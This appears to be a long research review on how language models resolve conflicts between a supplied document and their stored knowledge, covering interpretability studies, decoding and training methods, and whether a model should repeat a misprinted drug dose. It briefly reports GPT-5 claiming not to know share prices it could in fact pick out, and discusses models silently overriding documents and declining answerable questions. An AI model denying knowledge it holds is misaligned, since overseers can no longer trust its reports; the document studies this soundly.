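In one experiment, the model was told to ignore the context in both runs, but the question named a different country in each. The remembered capital entered the final position mainly between layers 13 and 18, although layer 24 also had to be patched. In another experiment, the model was told to follow the context in both runs, but the context named a different city in each. Patching only layers from 24 onward could be enough to transfer the context's answer.

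So the network registers the instruction at about the time the remembered answer starts to reach the final position, and before the context's answer gets there. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 then loads one answer or the other, depending on the instruction. If so, the instruction affects both what the network retrieves for the final position and which answer it gives.

But the experiment located the remembered answer only in runs where the model was told to *ignore* the context and had to use that answer, so it doesn't show that "Paris" is absent when the model is told to follow the context.

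The network could also retrieve "Paris" before the final position. In these prompts, the context comes first, then the instruction, then the question. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so if the network retrieves "Paris" when it processes the word "France" in the context, it does so whichever instruction follows.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found signs of such retrieval in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model continued with the false name 96% of the time. They converted the activations in each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. At the final position, the scores of the true and false names both rose steadily through the layers, to around 15 in the last ones. In the early layers, the true name scored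 highest at the position of the product's name.

This looks like a remembered answer that the network retrieves but doesn't give. However, the sentence calls for a company, so "Apple" might get some of its score just for being one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) also reports that over half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers. The product's name in these prompts usually includes the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model can give "Microsoft" a high score at that position without remembering who made the product. The early signal was weak for prompts about arts and entertainment, which rarely reveal the answer.

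Neither study compared an instruction to use the context with one to ignore it. To test whether the first instruction stops retrieval, a researcher would have to measure the score of "Paris" throughout the network under both instructions. The scores of other capitals would show how much of any rise in that score comes from the question asking for a city.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge by the different roles of its attention heads. They studied prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and in GPT-J.

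One experiment stopped the final position from drawing on particular words. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking "Rome" made the remembered answer more likely, and blocking "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. So the final position seems to get the remembered answer from the name of the country and the false answer from the false word. Jin and colleagues call the heads that contribute to the remembered answer memory heads, and those that contribute to the false answer context heads. Both kinds are in the middle and later layers.

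Researchers tested this by switching off attention heads in eight models. Removing heads that favored the context raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that favored memory raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Another experiment may explain why models keep an old answer more often when it appears in the prompt. When the prompt stated both the true and the false capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. It now copied that answer from the sentence that stated it instead of extracting it from the name of the country.

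These heads show how each answer can reach the output, but they reveal less about what an instruction does, because some of the models barely followed instructions. The table shows how often three of the models gave the context's answer to questions about capitals.

| Model | No instruction | Told to use the context | Told to use memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-J | 62.5% | 64.5% | 67.1% |
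| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 96.6% | 63.2% |

Telling GPT-2 XL to use its memory almost doubled the share of its answers that came from the context. Only Llama 2 responded very differently to the two instructions, but it too gave the context's answer more often when told to use its memory than when given no instruction.

Ortu and colleagues also found specialized heads, but the ones that favored the remembered answer did so mainly by lowering the false answer's score. Two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the heads' total push against the false answer. Both attended mainly to the false word in the prompt and did little to raise the true word's score, so "Apple" won mostly when the network lowered the score of "Google".

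When Ortu and colleagues made these two heads give the false word five times as much weight, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Adjusting three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. A network can therefore suppress an answer it would otherwise have given. But these networks suppressed the answer from the context, whereas an instruction to use only the document would have to suppress the remembered answer.

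Heads seem less clearly specialized in a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the specialized heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia, but in Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They also found that in GPT-2 small, changing the second half of the prompt from a repeated sentence to a question was alone enough to raise the share of true answers from 5% to almost 50%, about as much as adjusting the heads had. Much of what looked like following the context may have been the model completing a repeated sentence.

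Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, question whether heads have fixed roles. They switched off heads in a Gemma model one at a time and compared the effect under two kinds of false context, a single sentence and a longer, coherent passage. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the context was a single sentence. For two of them, removal lowered that probability when the context was the longer passage. Removing one of these two heads raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

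Combining changes didn't work reliably either. With the longer passages, changing the three most helpful components raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. *Memory vs. Context?* concludes from these results that changing a single head may not reliably move a model toward either source.

A "memory head" is therefore a head that favored memory on the prompts in a particular test. This fits Minder and colleagues' suggestion that a layer can load either answer. If the same heads can carry both answers, something earlier in the network must determine which one they carry, and the number Minder and colleagues found after layer 16 could be part of it. But the two findings come from different models, and Li and colleagues varied the context, not the instruction.

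### Telling a model not to think about something

A more direct way to study suppression is to tell a model to keep something out of its processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic published in 2025. Lindsey told the model to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". While the model wrote, he measured how closely its activations matched a pattern associated with that word.

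The match was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, but in both cases it was above the level for words that the prompt didn't mention. This basic result held in every Claude model tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Replacing the instruction with a promised reward for thinking about the word gave similar results.

So an instruction can change how strongly a large model represents something it isn't writing about. The trace that remains in the "don't think" condition is not very surprising, because the model has to read the word "aquariums" in the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that trying to suppress a word makes it more prominent than just mentioning it would.

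Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested that idea in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. The name comes from psychology experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear tended to think of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati told Llama 3.1 8B to avoid a concept and kept only the replies that avoided it. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the concept is present. They then compared the probe's estimates with those for similar prompts that left the concept out.

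At the final position, the instruction raised the probe's estimate most in layer 3, by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect faded in deeper layers. When the concept was requested instead of forbidden, the estimate stayed high through the middle and later layers. The network therefore seems to represent the forbidden concept and then reduce its influence on the next word.

When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged over the whole text, the concept was detectable in nearly every layer, by up to 0.63 more than without the instruction. This is weaker evidence of persistence, because the average evidently includes the words that name the concept. So they also forbade concepts by description, such as "large mammal living in arctic regions" for a white bear. The probe still detected the concept, most strongly in the last layer, where the difference was 0.53. The concept's name can't explain this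 result, though a description also evokes the concept.

They also report that the forbidden concepts measurably affected what the model wrote, even when it avoided the words. For example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might write more about cutting boards. The reply that brought up the Titanic's lifeboats is similar.

The prompts in these experiments name what the model should avoid, as in "Don't mention knives," whereas "use only the document" doesn't name Paris. The document instruction may therefore leave less of a trace of the excluded fact, although the question about France's capital could bring it up anyway. But it also gives the model less guidance, because it doesn't specify exactly what to suppress.

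### What the measurements mean for the three readings

The patching results add to the evidence that an instruction can make a model ignore what it knows, if ignoring is judged by the model's answers, because they locate layers where the instruction changes the answer. Developers can also use such findings to change a model's behavior directly.

On the support-level reading, a model has to exclude its memory of the French capital but keep its knowledge that capitals are cities and that the Earth is round. A switch between "context" and "memory" may be too crude for that. The experiments don't test whether setting the switch to "context" also removes the common knowledge a reader needs, because most of their answers are single words. Minder and colleagues did find that models give the context's answer more reliably when they can copy it than when they have to work it out. The researchers call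 for tests that combine context and memory.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) went beyond short answers and asked Llama models to write code. After a model solved a programming problem, they told it that a function it had used was out of date and asked again. The models still mostly used the old function. Bae and colleagues then trained a probe to detect, from activations at the start of the reply, whether an answer would follow memory or the prompt. They trained it on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested it on code. It did little better than guessing in most layers, but reached 80.65% in the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Picking the best of many layers makes the result look stronger than it is. At most, short answers and code share part of the same internal signal.

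The ignorance-level reading compares only outputs, so finding "Paris" inside the network wouldn't by itself count as a failure. But Ramnauth and Scassellati's results suggest that a suppressed concept can affect word choice. If researchers had access to the network, a probe could help them find knowledge that a model denies having, such as the share prices that GPT-5 "predicted".

Failing to find a fact would prove much less, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't detect. All the detailed work on heads and directions used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The Claude experiments included much more capable models but measured an unrelated word during a copying task, so they don't show whether a frontier model retrieves a remembered answer when told to use only the document.

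## Training and decoding methods that strengthen the instruction

Besides rewording the prompt, a developer who runs a model can change how it picks each word, train it further, or use a model that never learned the excluded facts. The first two methods mostly help with the answer-level and support-level readings. Leaving the facts out of the training data is the most direct way to satisfy the ignorance-level reading.

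### Subtracting the answer the model would give anyway

Before it writes a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compute the scores twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. Their method, context-aware decoding, favors the tokens that the document makes more likely. With $c$ for the context, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the next token, the new probability is

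$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid c, q)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, q)}{p(y \mid q)}\right)^{a}$$

The fraction is the number of times more likely the token becomes when the model has the document, and $a$ sets how much this counts. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score $s$, so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding scores. The same rule is therefore

$$\tilde{s}(y) = (1 + a)\, s(y \mid c, q) - a\, s(y \mid q)$$

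Suppose the document names London as the capital of France, and $a$ is 0.5.

| Token | Score with the document | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 × 4.0 − 0.5 × 5.0 = 3.5 |
| London | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 5.25 |

The document had already raised London's score by 3.5 points, but Paris started so far ahead that its score was still higher. The adjustment puts London ahead. If these were the only two possible tokens, London's probability would rise from 38% to 85%.

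With $a$ set to 1, context-aware decoding raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model from Meta, from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with swapped names. Shi and colleagues also applied it to summaries, with $a$ at 0.5. When they used ordinary decoding, the summary of an article about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally gave him the wrong first name and an invented age. Context-aware decoding left out both, as the support-level reading requires.

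The subtraction works on instructions too. In one test, the prompt asked for a proverb ending in "early" and began it with "Better late than". When Shi and colleagues applied the subtraction to scores computed with and without the request, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on such items rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. A developer could apply it to "use only the document" by including the document in both runs and the instruction in only one.

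This method makes the document count for more, but it doesn't erase the model's memory. A token that scores the same in both runs keeps its score whatever $a$ is. This helps preserve the grammar and common knowledge the model needs to write an answer. But if the document is a cookbook and the user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" will also score about the same in both runs, and the model will still answer with it.

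### When the document agrees or doesn't help

The subtraction can cause errors when the document agrees with the model. The right answer has a high score in both runs and gains little, while another word in the document may gain a lot. In an example with invented scores, a document names Paris as the capital of France and adds that French kings once governed from Versailles. Whether Paris or Versailles scores higher depends on $a$.

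| Token | With the document | Without it | Adjusted, $a$ = 0.5 | Adjusted, $a$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Versailles | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

At the higher setting, the model would answer "Versailles", although its memory and the document both support Paris.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found large drops in performance on unaltered documents. With $a$ set to 1, Llama 3 8B improved from 47.8% to 77.9% on documents with swapped names but fell from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA with its original passages. They proposed setting $a$ separately for each token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the document, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

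If the tokens in each table were the only ones possible, $a$ would be about 0.2 in the London example, which is still enough for London to win. In the Versailles example it would be about 0.02, and Paris would stay well ahead. In the tests, the adaptive version scored 82.5% on TriviaQA, close to ordinary decoding. On swapped names it scored 62.3%, so it lost about half of the earlier gain.

Documents that are on topic but don't contain the answer can also lower accuracy, and context-aware decoding can lower it further. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on passages with a misleading detail, such as a year close to the correct one. The model answered 60.4% of the questions correctly without the passages, 36.2% with them, and 11.4% with both the passages and context-aware decoding.

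Context-aware decoding could produce a wrong answer even when the passage was helpful. One question was who played Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter films, after the first actor died. The passage named Michael Gambon, and the model gave his name both with and without the passage. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

Tao and Agrawal's method keeps the choice the model would make without the document if the document barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident. Its accuracy on the misleading passages is 66.0% in the paper's main results but about 30% in two other tests in the same paper, so the benefit is uncertain.

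The remedy also has a different goal from the instruction. For example, a passage about US relations with China mentioned a 1978 announcement but not the date the two countries normalized relations. The remedy restored the model's remembered answer, January 1, 1979, and Tao and Agrawal count this as a success. But their prompt told the model to use "only the references above", so under the support-level reading, the model should have replied that the passage doesn't give the date.

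### Subtracting hindsight from a financial test

Shi and colleagues wanted to suppress outdated memories, but in a backtest the unwanted memories are accurate. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) adapts the subtraction to suppress these, in a method called FinCAD.

FinCAD runs the model twice. The first run gets the financial data for a stock on a given date. The second gets only the stock, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. An automatic search picks the wording of this instruction that makes the model best at recalling whether past share prices rose or fell. FinCAD subtracts the second run's scores from the first run's.

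FinCAD varies the strength of the subtraction by stock and date. Before each decision, it has the model complete a sentence such as "After June 30, 2015, Apple stock went" and compares the scores for "up" and "down". A strong preference may come from a memory of that quarter or from a general association between Apple and rising prices. FinCAD therefore subtracts only when the model is more confident than it usually is about that stock, and subtracts more if that confidence varies a lot from date to date.

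This approach uses the model's scores, so it might detect knowledge that direct questions miss. For example, GPT-5 could pick many share prices from a list even though it answered that it didn't know them. But the approach needs access to the scores, which companies often don't provide for their best models.

Li and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on five large technology stocks. For the years 2010 to 2020, which the training data covered, the method lowered the returns of Qwen2.5-14B by 45.4% on average. On Nvidia, the model turned $100,000 into $237,000 with the method, compared with $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, the method didn't change its results on three stocks and slightly improved them on the other two.

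Removing hindsight should produce that pattern. However, the uncorrected model had earned less on all five stocks than a buy-and-hold investor, so it is far from clear that memory had inflated its returns. Making the model trade more cautiously would also have lowered its returns, because prices rose so much in those years.

In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by risk-adjusted returns from trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and checked whether the ranking for 2010 to 2020 matched the one for 2025. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when they hid the fund's name, and to 0.48 when they replaced the prompt's warning about future knowledge with a stronger one. This suggests that subtraction works better than firmer wording, but the study covered only one later year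 and ran each condition once.

The method also affected unrelated tasks. The change in average accuracy on five general tests ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3, depending on the model, and one model lost 21.3 points on school mathematics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FinCAD removes the bias only partially, so it does not meet the ignorance-level reading.

### Training on false documents

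Subtraction roughly doubles the computing needed for each answer. Training requires more computing at first but adds none per answer. In counterfactual fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on passages they have altered to be false, and treat the false answer as correct.

Longpre and colleagues had already shown that this makes models follow documents more often. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, also wanted models to ignore irrelevant passages. Their training data combined four cases:

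| Passage | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Contains the true answer | The true answer, marked "from context" |
| Contains a false answer | The false answer, marked "from context" |
| Doesn't contain an answer | Its own remembered answer, marked "irrelevant context" |
| No passage | Its own remembered answer, marked "empty context" |

After this training, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM followed false passages 24 times as often as after ordinary training on questions and passages. Given a passage stating that David Gilmour and Roger Waters played in the Rolling Stones, a smaller model trained this way answered that they did, while models with other training answered "Pink Floyd".

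The training didn't teach the models the false answers. When asked the same questions without a passage, PaLM gave the false answer 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before the training.

Li and colleagues also confirmed Longpre and colleagues' finding that poor passages in training make a model rely more on memory. TriviaQA's passages come from a search engine, and many contain the answer's words without supporting the answer. When about 63% of the supposedly relevant passages had this defect, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM followed false passages 15% of the time. This rate rose to 33% when better filtering cut the share of defective passages to 5%. Removing TriviaQA from training raised the rate to 52%, with no false passages in the training data.

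This method serves the answer-level reading. When the passage doesn't contain an answer, the model answers from memory, which the support-level reading forbids. But it also marks the answer "irrelevant context", so a developer could automatically replace such answers with a statement that the document doesn't contain the answer.

A model can also learn from pairs of answers. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions with altered passages about well-known subjects. For each question, they wrote a faithful answer based on the passage and a stubborn one based on the real facts. They then trained models with direct preference optimization, which minimizes

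$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the passage and question, $y_f$ the faithful answer and $y_s$ the stubborn one. $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the probability under the model in training. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the faithful answer becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one.

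The table shows how often three models gave the passage's answer to the simplest questions. The prompt column combines an instruction with Zhou and colleagues' wording about Bob's opinion.

| Model | Original | Better prompt | Trained on faithful answers only | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

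Training on faithful answers alone had almost no effect, so the stubborn answers evidently mattered. The gain was smaller on questions that combined several facts. Qwen2 7B reached 61.2% when one of those facts was false.

The original rates are low compared with those of newer models that received a single false sentence. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer only 12.1% of the time. The rates are low partly because Bi and colleagues used a stricter test than most, failing any reply that also mentioned the real answer. The trained models learned from the same kind of passage used in this test, so the table probably overstates how much they would improve on a contract or a medical report.

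Later training sets are much larger. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used software to produce 99,094 passages with swapped names. The software can't check whether the result makes sense. In one passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox became the Amritsar White Sox.

Another of Ju and colleagues' examples is a question about which islands use the rufiyaa. The expected answer is Sri Lanka, but the edited passage, as printed, still names the Maldives. An audit of 200 items found no errors, but it checked only mechanical properties, such as whether the new name appeared. Mismatches like this matter because, as the experiments with PaLM showed, a model trained on answers its passages don't support learns to ignore passages.

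### Teaching a model when to decline

All of these false passages contain an answer, but a model meant to stay within a document also needs to decline when the answer isn't there. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each question with two nearly identical passages. One contained the evidence needed to answer, and the other had the key information removed, replaced or blurred. The prompt told the models to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't enough.

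Of 39 models, 35 answered when the passage lacked enough evidence much more often than they declined when it had enough. Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, answered 23% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7.5% of those it should have answered. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage no longer supported it, which suggests that it was answering from memory. In most model families, larger models did this more often.

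Zhang and colleagues then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's own responses and makes them more likely. With the weaker passage, the model scored +1 for declining to answer and −1 for any answer. With the complete passage, it scored +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for declining.

The researchers compared training on pairs with training in which the two kinds of passage came from different collections, one with questions that need several facts and the other with questions that need only one. The table shows the errors of Llama 3.1 8B.

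| Training | Several facts: answered without evidence | Several facts: declined with evidence | One fact: answered without evidence | One fact: declined with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7% | 45% | 6% |
| Complete passages only for several-fact questions | 63% | 3% | 1% | 62% |
| Complete passages only for one-fact questions | 3% | 96% | 83% | 1% |
| Pairs from both | 18% | 11% | 14% | 8% |

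With mismatched collections, the model apparently learned to recognize the type of question and answered or declined on that basis, without checking the evidence. Pairs prevent this because both examples in a pair contain the same question.

Paired training is the strongest evidence in this section for the support-level reading, though it made Llama decline slightly more questions that it should have answered. A higher share of examples with complete passages led to more unsupported answers, and a higher share with incomplete passages led to more unnecessary refusals. Effects on general tests were small and mixed. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 34.9% to 31.0%, while its score on a mathematics test rose from 79.8% to 81.4%.

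Memory still interfered after the training. Llama gave the correct answer for 86% of the true ConFiQA passages but only 47% of the false versions of the same passages, up from 30% before training. Clues left in the edited passages may account for some of the remaining difference.

### Removing the knowledge instead

None of these methods removes the excluded facts from the weights. Machine unlearning is meant to do that, by changing a trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Some unlearning methods train the model further on a "forget set", the material it should lose, while others edit the weights that produce particular facts.

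In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is impractical for backtests because it can damage neighboring knowledge and each model would need separate treatment for every stock and date. A complete forget set is also hard to write because other facts imply the excluded ones. Direct questions can't confirm that every excluded fact is gone.

Unlearning is also less convenient than an instruction, mainly because the user can't undo it, so a developer would have to keep a second copy of the model for tasks that need its full knowledge.

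The cleaner option is to train a new model only on text from before a certain date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of such models. One of them was trained on text up to 1999, so it can be tested on more than two decades of later events. The examples that teach it to follow instructions also predate the cutoff, since modern examples could reveal later facts.

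*DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, one for each yearly data cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which took around 2,000 hours on an A100 GPU. A university can afford this, but the models are far smaller than the ones people want to test.

These models are less capable as a result. ChronoGPT-Instruct's developers acknowledge that it performs worse than current models. They recommend comparing it with ordinary models of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate how much hindsight adds to a forecast. They describe this estimate as a conservative lower bound.

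Tests for leaked knowledge have so far been inconclusive. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested both series and a third, TiMaGPT, on its questions about the US economy. The models' accuracy was close to chance for dates after their cutoffs, as expected without a leak, but also for dates before them. They had learned so few of these facts that the test couldn't have detected a leak of similar facts from later years. A leak is possible because a web page with an old date may contain later edits.

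Even so, models like these make it possible to test the ignorance-level reading properly. The DatedGPT models have the same design and differ mainly in when their training text ends, so a researcher could tell the 2024 model to answer as if it were 2013 and measure how far its answers differ from the 2013 model's. But the models have just 1.3 billion parameters, so a failure might only show that the 2024 model is bad at following instructions. The comparison would be much more useful with larger models.

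### When the trusted document is wrong

A model trained to follow its documents will also repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues counted it as an error when a model accepted a drug dose from a page they had falsified, but Context-DPO would reward that answer.

Bi and colleagues report that their training did not reduce performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. But those questions come without documents, so the result doesn't show whether the trained models trust documents too much. A better test would be to give the models the falsified pages before and after training, with an instruction to use their own judgment.

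One defense of such training is that a person who restricts a model to a document accepts responsibility for what the document says. This argument is reasonable for a teacher with an answer key or a novelist with an invented history, but it is less convincing when a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about a dose, because a developer wrote the instruction and the patient may not know it exists.

Li, Rawat and colleagues suggest that a model should rank reliable documents above its own knowledge and less reliable documents below it. But their training covered only one document at a time, and a search system often can't determine which of its results are reliable.

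A better solution is to make the model's trust in the passage depend on the instruction. The training data for Context-DPO always rewarded the passage's answer, so it didn't teach the model to recognize when a user wants something else. Training on opposite instructions, as Minder and colleagues did, can teach this, but they tested it only on questions with short answers. Context-aware decoding offers similar control without training, because a developer can set $a$ to zero whenever a user asks for the model's own judgment.

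## What a model should do when told to use only the document

Suppose a hospital prints a leaflet for patients going home with paracetamol, a common painkiller. The leaflet should limit adults to 8 tablets of 500 mg in 24 hours, but a misprint says 18. That is 9 grams, more than twice the usual daily maximum and enough to cause serious liver damage. Someone gives the leaflet to a language model and asks it to write a summary using only the document.

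Whoever wrote the instruction probably wasn't thinking of misprints. The model could repeat the 18, write 8 instead, repeat the 18 with a warning, or decline to write the summary. Researchers disagree about which of these is right, and they have to decide before they can score any replies.

### Repeating the document

On the strictest view, the model should summarize the leaflet as printed, including the 18 tablets. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) score models this way in *FaithEval*. For about 1,000 of their 4,900 problems, they took grade-school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. They prompt the model being tested for the exact answer, "using only the information provided in the context", and count a reply as correct if it mentions the false answer. By the same rule, if the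 document is about a moon made of marshmallows, the example in the paper's title, a model asked what the moon is made of should answer "marshmallows".

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a document, but when given the false document, it gave the document's answer only 47.5% of the time. The passages were clear enough, since people found the expected answer in 95% of a sample. This tests the answer-level reading. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the standard is still in use. Zhang and colleagues apply it even to true answers. If a model gives the right answer when the passage doesn't contain it, they count this as an error and call it "internal knowledge leakage".

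The main argument for strict faithfulness is that people need to know what a tool will do. An editor proofreading the leaflet needs the summary to repeat the misprinted 18. If the model quietly wrote 8, the summary would look fine and the leaflet would go to the printer with the misprint. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". That fits this view, although OpenAI aimed to maximize users' autonomy only as far as was "safe and feasible".

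The argument assumes that someone will compare the summary with the leaflet and know enough to spot the problem. A patient who reads only the summary won't compare the two or spot the problem. For that patient, a faithful summary is as dangerous as the leaflet, and perhaps more so if it is shorter and easier to follow.

### Letting the model's knowledge win

The opposite view is that the model should write 8, because 8 is true. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) scores models by this standard. Lai and Huang wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One supports the true answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one doesn't settle the matter. The true answer always counts as correct, even when the prompt tells the model to give the passage priority.

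Their prompts differ mainly in which source the model should follow when the passage conflicts with its own knowledge. The Baseline prompt tells the model to use both sources and, if they disagree, to "provide the answer you believe is correct". Verify tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer mainly from the passage or abstain. Adversarial-Aware warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and includes the rule "Your own knowledge takes precedence over the provided context."

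The table shows how often five models gave the planted false answer to questions about events before their knowledge cutoffs. The last column combines two rates, one for the questions each model could answer without a passage and one for the questions it couldn't.

| Model | Baseline | Verify | Adversarial-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25.2% |
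| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66.0% |

Asking the models to check the passage made them accept more false answers. One question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. Given a passage that falsely named Julian Castro, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify.

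The likely reason is that Verify also makes the passage the primary source. On 902 questions about later events, a prompt that treated the passage as the primary source without any check raised the rate of false answers in all five models, and Verify brought it back down somewhat. Other differences in the prompts' wording may have affected this comparison. But Verify mostly tells the model to check whether the passage is relevant, sufficient and consistent with itself, and a leaflet with one wrong digit can meet all three criteria.

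Telling the models to put their own knowledge first barely changed their accuracy on the older events when the passages were true. Accuracy under Adversarial-Aware stayed within one percentage point of Baseline. But even with this prompt, the models gave the false answer far more often when they didn't know the true one. They gave it on 12.9% to 53.5% of the questions they could answer without a passage, and on 44.0% to 84.5% of the others. For events after their cutoffs, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions without a passage. Lai and Huang tested Adversarial-Aware with o4-mini on 902 of these questions, and it still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% under Baseline.

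The obvious objection is that the model may be wrong or out of date. *FutureBench* is a weak test of this, because a question about a new event seldom has an older answer that the model could give instead. Official advice on a drug does get revised, and a model trained before a revision could replace the current advice in a leaflet with the old advice. An unusual number may also be deliberate. A leaflet for patients with liver disease might set a limit of four tablets, and a model that replaced this with the usual eight would endanger those patients.

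In either case, nobody would know that the model had changed anything. In all their main prompts, Lai and Huang tell the model to output only the final answer, so it has no way to mention the conflict. That is fine for scoring short answers, but silently changing a medical document is hard to defend, even when the change is right.

### Following the document and disclosing the conflict

A model could instead give the leaflet's limit of 18 tablets and add a note: "This is not from the leaflet. The usual limit for adults is 8 tablets in 24 hours, so please check the leaflet's figure with a pharmacist before anyone uses it." The editor still sees what the leaflet contains, and a patient gets a warning. The model doesn't need to be certain that the leaflet is wrong, because a mistaken note would only lead to an unnecessary phone call.

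In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do this unprompted. They started with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer but that every model in the study could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B.

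For each question, a language model wrote a document that treated the wrong answer as established fact. The documents came in three styles: a three-sentence social media post, a short encyclopedia-style article with citations, and a formal research paper. The model then received a request to use the document. Low-stakes requests were for personal use, while high-stakes requests were for material that came from a source with institutional authority and that a defined audience would rely on.

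One question concerns a young man with a stab wound to the chest, inaudible heart sounds and dangerously low blood pressure. He needs a doctor to drain the fluid around his heart, but the document recommends draining the chest cavity. The low-stakes request is for help with personal study notes. The high-stakes request is for help updating an emergency department's protocol, which closely resembles the leaflet case.

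Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged each response mainly on whether it did the task at all and whether it flagged a conflict with the document's central claim. For refusals, the judge also checked whether the response offered a concrete alternative. For responses that did the task, it checked whether they corrected the claim, let a reader tell the document's statements from the model's own, and gave the reader enough information to verify the claim independently.

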